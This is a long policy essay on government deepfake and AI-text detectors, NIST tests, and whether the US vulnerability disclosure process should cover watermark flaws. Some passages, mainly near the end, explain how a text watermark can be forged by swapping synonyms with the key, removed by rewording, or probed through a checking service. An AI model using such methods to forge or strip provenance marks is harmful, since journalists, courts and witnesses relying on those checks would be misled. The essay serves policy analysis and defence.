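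Law enforcement has also turned to Hive. In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security published a redacted justification for buying a three-month trial of Hive's product without competitive bidding, for no more than $250,000. The trial was for the Cyber Crimes Center of Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates child sexual abuse among other crimes. According to HigherGov (2025), the department argued that reports of abuse had risen sharply and that automatic sorting would let investigators concentrate on cases with real victims.

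The worst mistake in this work is a false positive, which labels a photograph of a real child as synthetic. British officers can face up to a million abuse images on one seized phone, according to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. If all of them were genuine, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would mark 10,000 as synthetic, and investigators who set those aside might never look for the children in them. HigherGov's summary mentions Hive's precision but includes no error rate. An overall error rate would be of little use to an offender, so the department would seem to lose little by publishing one.

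### Testing other people's detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of detectors that others have built. In its Open Media Forensics Challenge, teams uploaded their detectors' outputs and NIST showed the results on a leaderboard.

A more detailed public record comes from a text contest that NIST launched in 2024. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which teams could submit systems that summarise sets of articles, detectors that separate those summaries from human ones, or both. The first round tested 50 detector submissions on summaries by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AUCs ranged from about 0.4, which is worse than guessing, to a perfect 1. One submission scored every GPT-3.5 summary at or near zero, rating them all as almost certainly human. Others rated human writing as almost certainly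 machine-written.

The study also exposed a problem with AUC, the figure developers most like to advertise. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks texts. A detector that gave every human text 0.8 and every AI text 0.9 would have a perfect AUC, but anyone who treated those scores as probabilities and flagged everything above 0.5 would wrongly flag every human text as AI.

Iyer and colleagues reported Brier scores as well as AUC. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a detector's score and the right answer, so a perfect detector gets zero and one that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. One submission had an AUC of 0.968 against GPT-4 but a Brier score of 0.234 on the human texts, barely better than always answering 0.5. They warn that reading such a detector's scores as probabilities would cause many false positives. An agency that publishes only an AUC doesn't show whether its detector's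 scores can be read as probabilities, which is what a wrongly accused person most needs to know.

NIST published results for individual pairs of generator and detector, which are riskier to release than overall figures. In the third round, one detector's AUC fell to 0.008 against one generator. But the results tables identify outside teams only by codes, so readers learn that some generators evade most detectors without learning which ones. The two generators NIST named, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were already old when the results came out. This seems a sensible compromise, and other agencies could easily copy it.

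Detectors generally improved over the three rounds, though each round used a different test set. The contest covered only summaries, and each was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, whereas most disputed documents are less clear-cut.

NIST staff are now building a harder test, closer to what investigators face, because detectors do much worse in operational use than in academic tests. According to NIST's *GenAI*, the staff start with faces of people who don't exist, swap them into other scenes and check the results against face verification software. They also alter images to fool detectors while keeping them realistic to people.

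NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, last updated in August 2026, sets out a parallel plan for forensic laboratories. NIST is writing guidelines and a practice kit that teach examiners to test a tool on material like their own cases, including low-quality surveillance footage, and to retest it after every software update. The kit relies on AUC and on ROC curves, which plot the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine items wrongly flagged at every cut-off. A laboratory that reported only the AUC would repeat the problem in the text contest. With the ROC curve, a defence lawyer could find the false positive rate at the cut-off the examiner used.

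Watermarks have been a smaller part of this public work. NIST scheduled a contest on embedding and detecting image watermarks for October 2026. When NIST listed the contest as under way, it had not yet released the evaluation plan.

### Britain

The UK government has published much about its contests and collaborations but few results. Its first Deepfake Detection Challenge, in 2024, gave participants eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic items. It received 17 submissions, and solutions from four teams advanced to benchmark testing and user trials. According to the government, the organisers concluded that data closer to real operations would have helped.

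The same account mentions EVITA ("evaluating video, text and audio"), a detection tool that the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) wanted to develop further. Contractors built a "gold standard" test set that covered, among other things, detectors of child abuse material. The government describes the testing as comprehensive but gives no error rates for EVITA.

A tender that Dstl issued a few years earlier helps explain why a laboratory might keep some of its material secret. Stotles' *Media Authentication Evaluation Datasets* reproduces the notice, which offered £300,000 to £350,000 for a collection of real and falsified media, with work to begin by January 2023. Dstl wanted to test tools for analysts who monitor news and social media, and it asked for fakes that developers were unlikely to have seen. Keeping such data secret protects the validity of the test, not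 the strength of the detector. Developers would train on the data if it were published, which would spoil the test, but publishing the scores would not.

Dstl also told bidders that it could not accept software licences that would oblige it to publish any tool it built from the code. It gave no reason, and the work was not especially sensitive, since the data were to be held at OFFICIAL, the lowest British classification.

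In February 2026 the UK government announced what it called a world-first framework for evaluating deepfake detectors, aimed at fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The announcement, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, followed a four-day contest hosted by Microsoft with more than 350 participants, including Interpol and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Two weeks later, the framework's results were still to come, according to the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*. The government intends to use them to set expectations for industry, but neither announcement commits it to publishing scores for individual tools. Companies that have to meet a standard will presumably want to know how the government measured it, so some disclosure looks likely.

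### The European Union, South Korea and Japan

The European Union has tended to fund tools that journalists can use. EU research grants helped fund InVID-WeVerify, a free browser plug-in for checking images and videos. The French news agency AFP helped develop it. Anyone can install the plug-in, but its makers control access to some of the more advanced functions, reserving them for registered journalists, fact-checkers and researchers.

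In March 2024, South Korea's National Police Agency announced that it had built its own detection software. It trained the software on about 5.2 million items from 5,400 Koreans, since detectors trained mostly on Western faces were less accurate on Korean ones. The police put its success rate at about 80%, an unusually candid disclosure of a modest figure. They planned to use the results to steer investigations, not as direct evidence, which is a sensible restriction for a tool that is wrong about one file in five.

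Japan's defence ministry has shown interest in detection but has not disclosed a tool of its own. Its procurement agency and the US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran a joint contest on countering information warfare, which PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025) won with a system that combines deepfake detection with software for tracking how stories spread online. The award shows what the two ministries were looking for but does not reveal their existing capabilities.

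| Programme | Method | Code | Error rates | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's MediFor and SemaFor | Described tool by tool | Partly released | Almost none in the catalogue | Anyone can use the released tools |
| Pentagon contract with Hive | Not disclosed | Not released | None announced | None to the Pentagon's copy |
| Homeland Security trial of Hive | Not disclosed | Not released | None in the public summary | None |
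| NIST text contest | Test procedure published | Detectors not part of the release | Published for each pair, with teams under codes | Teams could enter |
| Britain's EVITA | Purpose only | Not released | None in the government's account | None described |
| Britain's 2026 framework | Outline only | Not released | Still to come in February 2026 | None described |
| InVID-WeVerify (EU-funded) | Published | Published | In some research papers | Free, with some functions for registered professionals |
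| South Korean police software | Training data outlined | Not released | About 80% success | None |

The table includes only programmes that governments chose to reveal or had to disclose under their purchasing rules. Among them, the agencies that use detectors in real cases publish the least about errors, while the standards agency, which makes no accusations, publishes the most.

### Governments that want to make fakes

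Some governments also want synthetic content for their own purposes. A procurement document that The Intercept reported on in March 2023 listed deepfakes among the technologies that US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, wanted for influence operations. A later list, reported in October 2024, included tools to create convincing online personas of people who don't exist, with photographs and video that social media algorithms would not detect. Neither document shows that anyone supplied these technologies or that the military used them.

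An agency with such ambitions has a reason to want detection to stay weak. If its staff found a flaw common to the detectors that platforms use, reporting it would put their own personas at risk. The Special Operations Command, DARPA and the DIU all belong to the same department, which is therefore funding work both to detect fakes and to help them evade detection.

The conflict is real but easy to overstate. A detector flaw that hides a fake persona run by the United States also hides one run by Russia, and American voters are a tempting target. DARPA has published its detection tools, which is evidence against the idea that the Pentagon wants the public to go without detectors, but the tools' age makes that evidence weak. No public document shows an agency withholding a detector or concealing a flaw to protect its own fakes.

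Making convincing fakes isn't evidence of an intention to deceive, either. Dstl's tender asked for some fakes treated with "anti-forensic techniques", which hide the traces a detector relies on, because analysts' tools would have to cope with such fakes. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* invites the public to build systems whose writing nobody can distinguish from a person's. Generating fakes and detecting them are closely related skills. In the 2024 contest, the team whose generator drove a rival detector's AUC to 0.008 had also entered some of the best detectors in the first round. A government that trains people to test detectors properly therefore also teaches them to evade detectors, and how they use that knowledge depends on which office employs them.

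### Are the secret detectors better?

No public evidence settles whether classified detectors, or classified methods of breaking watermarks, outperform the public ones.

The Hive contract is a hint that governments may not have detectors much better than commercial ones. In 2024 the intelligence community was due to receive a commercial detector, which would be odd if it already had something much better for everyday work. But $2.4 million over two years is a small sum for the Pentagon, and an agency might well use a commercial tool for routine screening and save its best one for important cases, where an opponent might learn something from each verdict.

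Governments probably have an advantage over companies in detecting some fakes but not others. An intelligence service may collect a hostile state's fakes before their release, or obtain the software that made them, and no company could train on that material. It may also learn who made a video from an informant or an intercepted message, and so not need a forensic detector. It has no such advantage against consumer generators, because companies can buy access to them too, and companies with many customers see a wider range of suspicious files. The British baseline is not very high. *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), published by the science and technology ministry (DSIT), describes detection technology as being in its early stages and the market as nascent.

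Even less is public about watermarks. None of the programmes above has published a method for removing, forging or reading a provider's watermark without the provider's consent. A secret method for removing text watermarks would add little, since simple rewording already works. A secret method for forging watermarks would be far more useful, and a government that had one would have good reason not to disclose it.

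An agency could disclose how well its detector performs without explaining how it works. It could run the detector on one of NIST's hidden test sets and let NIST publish the AUC and false positive rate under a code instead of the agency's name, as it did for the teams in the text contest. An opponent would gain little from this, and the public would learn whether the detector is good enough to be worth keeping secret.

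## Would a review like the one for software vulnerabilities work here?

An agency that learned how to forge a company's watermark would have to decide whether to tell the company. American agencies already face this choice when they find a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. They can report the flaw so that the maker fixes it, or keep quiet and use it to break into foreign computers. Since 2010 the US government has had a formal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have at stake.

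With some changes, the procedure would suit flaws in watermarks, but it would not suit detectors. It favors disclosure on the assumption that a repair will follow, whereas publishing a detector mostly helps people evade it.

### How the process works

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, sets the current rules for flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description, with a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret, to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. An agency that objects then has seven business days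 to seek agreement with the agency that found the flaw.

Disputes that remain go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. Its members come from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. If they cannot agree, they vote. An agency that loses can appeal up through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

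If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days and is supposed to check that the maker acts. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the board can also warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or let the maker find out by "indirect means", which the rules don't explain.

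The charter sorts the considerations into four groups. Defensive considerations include how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether the maker would produce a patch that users then install. For intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, the board considers how useful the flaw is, whether agencies could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would expose sources or methods. The commercial consideration is how industry would react if it learned that the government had known about the flaw. The international consideration is how other countries would react.

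These considerations have no numerical weights, but by default agencies should disclose a flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

The board does not review every flaw. An agreement with a seller or a foreign government can forbid disclosure, and agencies can also exempt flaws connected with sensitive operations. A classified annex lists the exact categories. Agencies must still report exempted flaws to the board's chair, and the members learn how many each agency has exempted.

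### The record so far

The government kept the whole procedure secret until 2014. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the procedure to support its denial, but left out that agencies had failed to follow it from 2010 to 2013. Zero Day reports Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that in those years the NSA reviewed the flaws it found without the other agencies, which the rules required it to involve. A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later forced the government to release a redacted copy of the rules.

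Pressure for more openness grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. Dark Reading (2017) describes the new charter as the Trump administration's response. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, and demanded payment to unlock them.

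WannaCry is a good argument for early disclosure, because many victims had not installed a patch released two months earlier, and more of them would have installed one released five years earlier. The attackers got the tool through a leak, not by finding the flaw themselves. An agency that considers only how likely others are to discover its secret will miss the risk of a leak, which applies equally to a secret way of forging watermarks.

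Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. In 2015, the NSA reported disclosing 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review in products made or used in the United States. Neither percentage came with the number of flaws. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first count in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 29 new ones and 10 that the board had chosen to keep secret in earlier years.

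The law also requires the office to report how many of the disclosed flaws have since been patched. The office gave this number as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps a tally of flaws that its AI models have found in open-source software. One update listed 2,300 reported flaws, 421 of them known to be patched.

The 39 disclosures don't reveal much without the number of flaws agencies kept. If the 90% share held, agencies disclosed 29 new flaws and kept about three, but they could have kept three hundred. Even an accurate 90% figure could mislead, since an agency might disclose nine minor flaws and keep the one that opens every phone. Zero Day notes that the office should have published a report for every year since 2018, but only the 2023 report was available when the site wrote about it.

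### How long does a secret stay secret?

The NSA calls flaws it thinks it can safely keep secret "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example in 2013 of a weakness that only someone with acres of supercomputers could exploit. If no rival can use a flaw, keeping it secret endangers nobody at home. But it is hard to know what rivals can do, and two research teams tried to estimate how often somebody else finds the same flaw.

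In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) covering 2002 to 2016. They believed the collection was similar to what a sophisticated state would hold. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, under 1% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than 18 months.

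Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that 12.7% of 2,679 serious flaws in four open-source products had been reported to the maker by two unconnected parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, the software that had the Heartbleed flaw, but that project kept poor records and credited just one of Heartbleed's two discoverers.

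An earlier version of their paper put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard, which published it. The researchers lowered the estimate after finding that some of Chrome's duplicate reports came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. They also dropped a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of the NSA's secrets might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws detected in use each year.

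Ablon and Bogart compared flaws chosen for hacking with flaws that became public. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws to makers, and many of these people examine the same popular products. They objected that Ablon and Bogart's RAND data were secret and that perhaps only 127 of the flaws had dates good enough to answer this question. Both methods miss the most worrying case, in which a hostile intelligence service finds the flaw and tells nobody, so both rediscovery rates are probably too low.

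If the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw stays at 6% a year, the chance that nobody else has found it after three years is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 83%.

| Share found by others each year | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, close to the RAND estimate | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| 12.7%, the average in *Taking Stock* | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 20%, close to the Android rate | 80% | 51% | 33% |
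| 50%, a hypothetical rate | 50% | 13% | 3% |

The rediscovery rate is probably not constant. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so a secret that survives its first months may be safer afterwards. But people have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has patched it, so later rediscoveries may go uncounted. An agency also keeps more than one secret. With ten unrelated flaws and a rediscovery rate of 6% a year, there is an 84% chance that someone else will find at least one of them within three years.

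Ablon and Bogart explain how a low rediscovery rate could justify keeping flaws secret. If software contains so many flaws that attackers can always find another, repairing one protects users only a little. If flaws are very hard to find, nobody else is likely to find this one. The opposing argument is that even a small chance of rediscovery is too much when the harm could be as great as WannaCry's. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose the flaws the NSA holds, which is awkward for people who expect the process to produce disclosure.

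### What AI has done to the odds

Both estimates date from before AI models became good at finding flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says AI has also increased the risk that several parties will find the same flaw. Project Zero publishes the details of each flaw 90 days after telling the maker, and plans to cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

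Attackers may not need the details of a flaw to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before a patch was public, after he told them roughly what it was about. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, thinks confidentiality now matters much less because attackers can use their own AI models to look for the same flaws (*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*).

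The 50% row in the table is a guess at what this might mean, since nobody has published a new rediscovery rate. Even a 20% rate would weaken the "nobody but us" argument, because a secret would have only about an even chance of lasting three years.

*After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the equities process must change to handle the coming surge of flaws found by AI. According to the law firm Steptoe, an executive order of June 2026 already told agencies to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find flaws and coordinate their repair, with the NSA's director among its members. The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, which is called Gold Eagle (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government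 had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The NSA therefore helps oversee a programme that may find flaws the NSA is keeping secret. If clearinghouse staff find one, someone will have to decide whether to repair it, and the equities process would be the natural place to make that decision.

### Where a watermark resembles software and a detector doesn't

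The charter covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", which could include a watermark, but it excludes misuse of a product's available features. An agency could reasonably argue that rewording a text to remove its watermark is only ordinary editing. Everyone already knows that rewording works, so there is nothing to review. Forging a watermark is harder to exclude, because it makes the provider's checker return a false answer. Adding a sentence to the charter that expressly includes watermarks would remove the doubt.

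Like a software maker, a provider can repair a reported flaw, and in one respect more easily. It can change its key or watermarking method on its own servers, and every image it generates from then on will carry the new mark, whereas Microsoft had to wait for the owners of millions of computers to install its patch. Changing the servers doesn't fix downloaded generators, since old copies will keep adding the old mark.

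As with a leaked key, the repair does nothing for images already in circulation. Someone who forges the old mark today can claim that the image is old. If the provider stops recognising that mark, it can no longer identify the synthetic images that really carry it.

Disclosing a software vulnerability helps protect users because the developer can patch it, but disclosing how a forensic detector works could make fakes harder to recognise. If the government told a generator's developer which trace a detector relies on, the developer could remove that trace, and the detector would stop working.

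The chance that others will make the same discovery also matters in a different way for detectors. For a software flaw, a high chance is a reason to disclose, because a criminal who finds the flaw can do harm. When others are likely to find the trace a detector relies on, a journalist who finds it endangers nobody, but the makers of fakes will probably find it too and remove it, so the secret will soon be worth little. An agency might then use the detector heavily while it still works, or share it with newsrooms, because it would be giving up less.

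A weakness in somebody else's detector, however, resembles a software flaw. If an agency discovers how to get fakes past a social media platform's detector, the platform can retrain it once warned, but its users remain exposed if the agency keeps quiet. Retraining is less reliable than a patch, but that isn't a good reason to withhold the warning. The board should therefore review weaknesses in detectors, and a separate procedure should decide who may use the government's own detectors.

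| What the agency has | Who can repair it | Cost of keeping quiet | Cost of disclosing it | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to forge a watermark | The provider, for new content | Others may discredit genuine images | Forgers learn of it if the news spreads before the repair | Tell the provider |
| A way to remove a watermark | The provider, only partly | Usually small, because other methods exist | Helps people hide the origin of fakes | Tell the provider, without urgency |
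| A way to read a foreign provider's marks | The provider | Small, unless the marks identify users | The agency loses a way to trace fakes | Keep it, with regular review |
| A weakness in someone else's detector | The detector's owner | Fakes get past people who trust the detector | Evaders learn of it if the news spreads before retraining | Tell the owner |
| Its own forensic detector | Nobody, in the sense that matters here | Newsrooms and courts go without it | Fakes become harder to detect | Decide separately |

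### A forged watermark before the board

Suppose staff at an agency collect a very large number of images from a popular generator and work out how to add its watermark to any photograph. The provider's public checker then wrongly identifies the photograph as the generator's output. The staff submit the method to the secretariat and recommend keeping it secret. No public document shows that an agency has such a method.

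The board would begin with the defensive considerations. The generator is popular, so newsrooms and platforms often check for its mark. If police in another country shot protesters and a witness posted a photograph, an official could add the forged mark and spread the marked copy. Anyone who checked that copy would be wrongly told that it was synthetic. The witness would still have an unmarked original, but marks are easy to remove, so people might think the witness had removed this one. Governments with something to hide would be eager to do this and would need only public images and computing power.

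A board used to reviewing software flaws might underrate the harm from forged watermarks. The charter's priorities are the internet's core infrastructure, other critical systems and the US economy, and a forged mark on a photograph damages none of these. The victims are individuals, many of them abroad. The harm is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows how many editors have rejected a genuine picture because of a watermark. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge the risk of their own flaws, because they don't know everywhere their code ends up.

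The provider can protect new images by changing its method. It can also compare disputed older images with its records of what its system generated, if it kept any. On the day it hears from the agency, it can add a warning to the checker that the old mark isn't proof, at almost no cost.

Nobody has measured rediscovery for watermarks, so it is uncertain how soon others would find the method. Rediscovery rates for software are a poor guide because they come from large programs with thousands of flaws, while only a few watermarks are widely used. Many academics study those watermarks, and Milis and colleagues have already shown that some text watermarks can be reconstructed from marked output. A method that relies on public images is therefore a weak candidate for "nobody but us", even if it needed a lot of computing. The case would be different if the agency had obtained the key from a spy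 inside the company. Rivals might never get the key, and the agency could not easily explain its warning without endangering the spy.

The board would find that the agency has less intelligence to lose than it would with a software flaw. EternalBlue let the NSA enter computers and collect what was on them, but forging a watermark collects nothing. An agency could use forgery to discredit genuine footage or to make a fake look like the work of a particular company's system, but it could also do these things in other ways. The best argument for keeping the method secret is that the same research might let the agency read the marks and trace propaganda to its source, and the provider's repair might prevent that.

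Replacing a lost capability can be expensive. RAND's *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. But those weapons give access to an enemy's systems, and a forged watermark has no comparable military use.

Under the commercial heading, the board would consider how providers would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. Agencies want providers to help trace fakes and perhaps check marks with their keys, and providers might refuse both. Providers would also have to explain to customers in other countries why the US government had left their watermark open to forgery.

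The international consequences could be worse. Broadcasters and investigators in allied countries check the same watermarks. If a leak revealed that an American agency could forge them, any government caught on film could claim that the United States had made the evidence, or had tampered with the mark that showed a video to be fake. Either claim would be hard to refute even if the agency had never used its method.

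I would expect a board that took all four groups seriously to tell the provider, and the decision doesn't look close.

The decision would be closer for a method of removing marks from images. The provider could only partly fix that weakness, and other people probably have methods of their own, so keeping the method secret would do less harm and disclosing it would do less good.

### Telling the provider, then everyone else

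Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately, give the maker time to repair it and then publish. The same sequence could work for a forged watermark. The agency would send the provider forged images and an explanation of the method, and the provider would change its watermark. Other companies might need a warning too, since companies can share a watermark, as Google and OpenAI do with SynthID.

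A software maker can patch a flaw quietly and leave its users safe, but a provider that changes its watermark has to tell the public, because otherwise people will go on trusting old marks that a forger can imitate. How far trust should fall depends on the image. If 100 out of 1,000,000 marked images are forgeries, a mark is right 99.99% of the time, which is good enough for labelling ordinary posts. But forgers choose images that matter. If all 100 forgeries are among 200 disputed images, the mark is right for only half of them.

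Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw at a set deadline even if the maker has done nothing, because the threat of publication makes companies act. Doing the same with a method of forgery would give it to forgers while the provider was still using the old mark. It would be better to publish a warning at the deadline and hold back the method until the provider has switched. Even the warning carries some risk, since Schneier's example suggests that a rough description can be enough for an AI agent to work out the rest. But a provider that controls its own servers should not need long to switch, so 30 days seems a fair limit.

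Some cases will need more time, and Project Zero handles these well by recording each exception publicly. It has made five in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The equities process's list of exceptions is classified.

### Objections to the process

When the 2010 rules became public, civil liberties groups complained that only government agencies took part, with no independent oversight. The 2017 charter names the member agencies, but the votes are still secret. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often the agencies that hack outvote the ones that defend. If the process covered watermarks, no member would represent journalists, courts or witnesses abroad, though the State and Commerce departments would come closest.

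Defenders can reply that a board discussing live intelligence operations has to meet in secret, and that the congressional intelligence committees receive classified figures. Britain shows that more oversight is possible. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, has a similar process, which the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent overseer of surveillance, has had the power to examine since 2022. An overseer with a security clearance could check decisions about watermarks without publishing them.

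The exemption for non-disclosure agreements is harder to defend. Zero Day explains that a seller would want such an agreement so they could sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other people are especially likely to have. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, compared with 6.9 years for the whole collection. Agencies could answer that sellers would otherwise refuse to deal with them, and that the flaws would reach other buyers anyway. But an agency could also use the exemption to buy a tool for forging watermarks without ever submitting it to the board. Congress or the White House could prevent this by forbidding agencies to sign non-disclosure agreements that cover watermarks the public relies on.

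Critics also object that agencies judge their own tools. The agency that finds a flaw recommends what to do with it, and the NSA runs the secretariat. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two security specialists, doubt that the process can handle the technical and operational questions at all, and Lawfare quotes them calling it "ill-equipped". But the agency that found a flaw usually understands it best, and other agencies can object to its recommendation. In 2023, agencies disclosed ten flaws that they had earlier decided to keep secret, which shows that the yearly review sometimes changes the result, but not why.

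The conflict of interest is greater for synthetic content if the agency that finds a watermark flaw also wants to make convincing fakes. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department and already tests detectors, could assess how serious the flaw is before the board votes. The agencies would still make the operational judgement, but the agency that wants to keep the method secret would no longer make the technical one.

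Publishing annual totals of the flaws agencies keep secret is a modest improvement for software but could backfire for watermarks. Software has so many flaws that a rival would learn little from the count. But if agencies reported keeping one watermark flaw secret, researchers would have only a few watermarks to search for it. The public total should therefore combine watermark and software flaws, and the independent overseer should see the separate figures.

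None of this would last unless Congress made it law. Only the reporting requirement in the equities process is set by statute, so a president can change the rest and need only notify the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day he could easily imagine the default shifting to keeping flaws secret unless there is a reason to disclose them. If that happened, a watermark rule that existed only in the charter would change too.

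## Can everyone check a watermark without being able to forge or remove it?

Governments would have fewer watermark secrets to argue over if providers could safely publish everything needed to check a mark, but nobody has managed this for text. In October 2026 Milis and colleagues wrote that no cryptographic design was yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once. Preventing removal is nearly impossible, because rewording strips text watermarks whether or not the attacker can see a detector. Researchers have therefore concentrated on preventing forgery and on letting outsiders recognise a mark without learning how to make one.

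### What the key does

As in the loaded-dice example, the key and the last few words determine which words the scheme favours at each step. If it always favours half of the vocabulary, an unmarked passage of 100 words will contain about 50 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 70 is four standard deviations above average, which happens by chance in about one in 25,000 unmarked passages. A tester who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 would set the cut-off at 66 favoured words.

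Schemes such as Gumbel-max, which favour no words overall, use the key as their source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly where players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look random, but anyone who knows pi can tell from a record of the game that they came from it.

The comparison also shows why the key is dangerous. Anyone who knows pi can write out the record of a game that nobody played, and it will pass the same test. Similarly, a forger with the watermark key can take 100 words written by a person, about 50 of which match by chance, and work through them from left to right, trying synonyms for each word that doesn't match. Each synonym has an even chance of matching, so at least one of three will match seven times out of eight. Twenty successful swaps raise the number of matches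 from about 50 to about 70.

Besides discrediting individual writers, an attacker who can forge a watermark could mark so much human writing that nobody trusts the detector, as Fairoze, Garg and colleagues warn in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. Forgery would also weaken the provider's defence when it is accused of producing a harmful text, because it could no longer rely on its watermark being absent from text it didn't produce.

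### Keeping the detector on the provider's server

A provider can avoid publishing the key by checking content on request. Users submit a file and learn only whether it carries the mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes such a service, which anyone can use for images and, since July 2026, for audio. Anthropic checks text for its own mark, but only for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

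A detector that returns only a verdict gives a forger almost no help, but it helps someone removing a watermark decide when to stop. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries and answering at random when a text falls close to the cut-off. Random answers would make the cut-off harder for an attacker to find, but honest users with borderline texts would also get random answers.

Fairoze and colleagues raise two other objections to these services. Users have to hand over the content, and someone checking whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send that summary to an AI company. Providers also have a conflict of interest. If a company is in court because its model allegedly wrote something harmful, the court can't reasonably rely on that company to test for the mark.

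A zero-knowledge proof could deal with the conflict of interest. This cryptographic technique lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. *PVMark* (2025) adds such a proof to existing watermark detectors. The provider runs its private detector and issues the verdict with a proof, which lets anyone check that the provider followed the procedure without seeing the key.

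The proof must also show that the provider used the right key. Otherwise a dishonest provider could disown an embarrassing text by correctly running its detector with a key it never used for watermarking. To prevent this, the provider would have to commit to each key before using it, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the key.

Even then, the proof lets people trust the verdict, but the detector remains private. The provider still sees every text submitted and can refuse to run the test. A proof seems most useful for a court or regulator that can compel the provider to answer, but it does little for a newsroom whose request the provider ignores.

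### Signing the text itself

Digital signatures offer a way to check a watermark without the provider. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign.

Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature of this kind in the text. The model writes an opening passage as usual. The software computes a hash of the passage, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single word changes. It signs the hash and converts the signature into a string of ones and zeros. The model then writes the next few words, and the software hashes them to get a one or a zero. If the result doesn't match the first bit of the signature, the model tries different words. The process repeats for each bit until the text contains the whole signature.

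Anyone with the public key can recover the bits by hashing the same groups of words and then check the signature against the opening passage. The detector contains no secrets, so users can run it on their own computers without showing the text to anyone.

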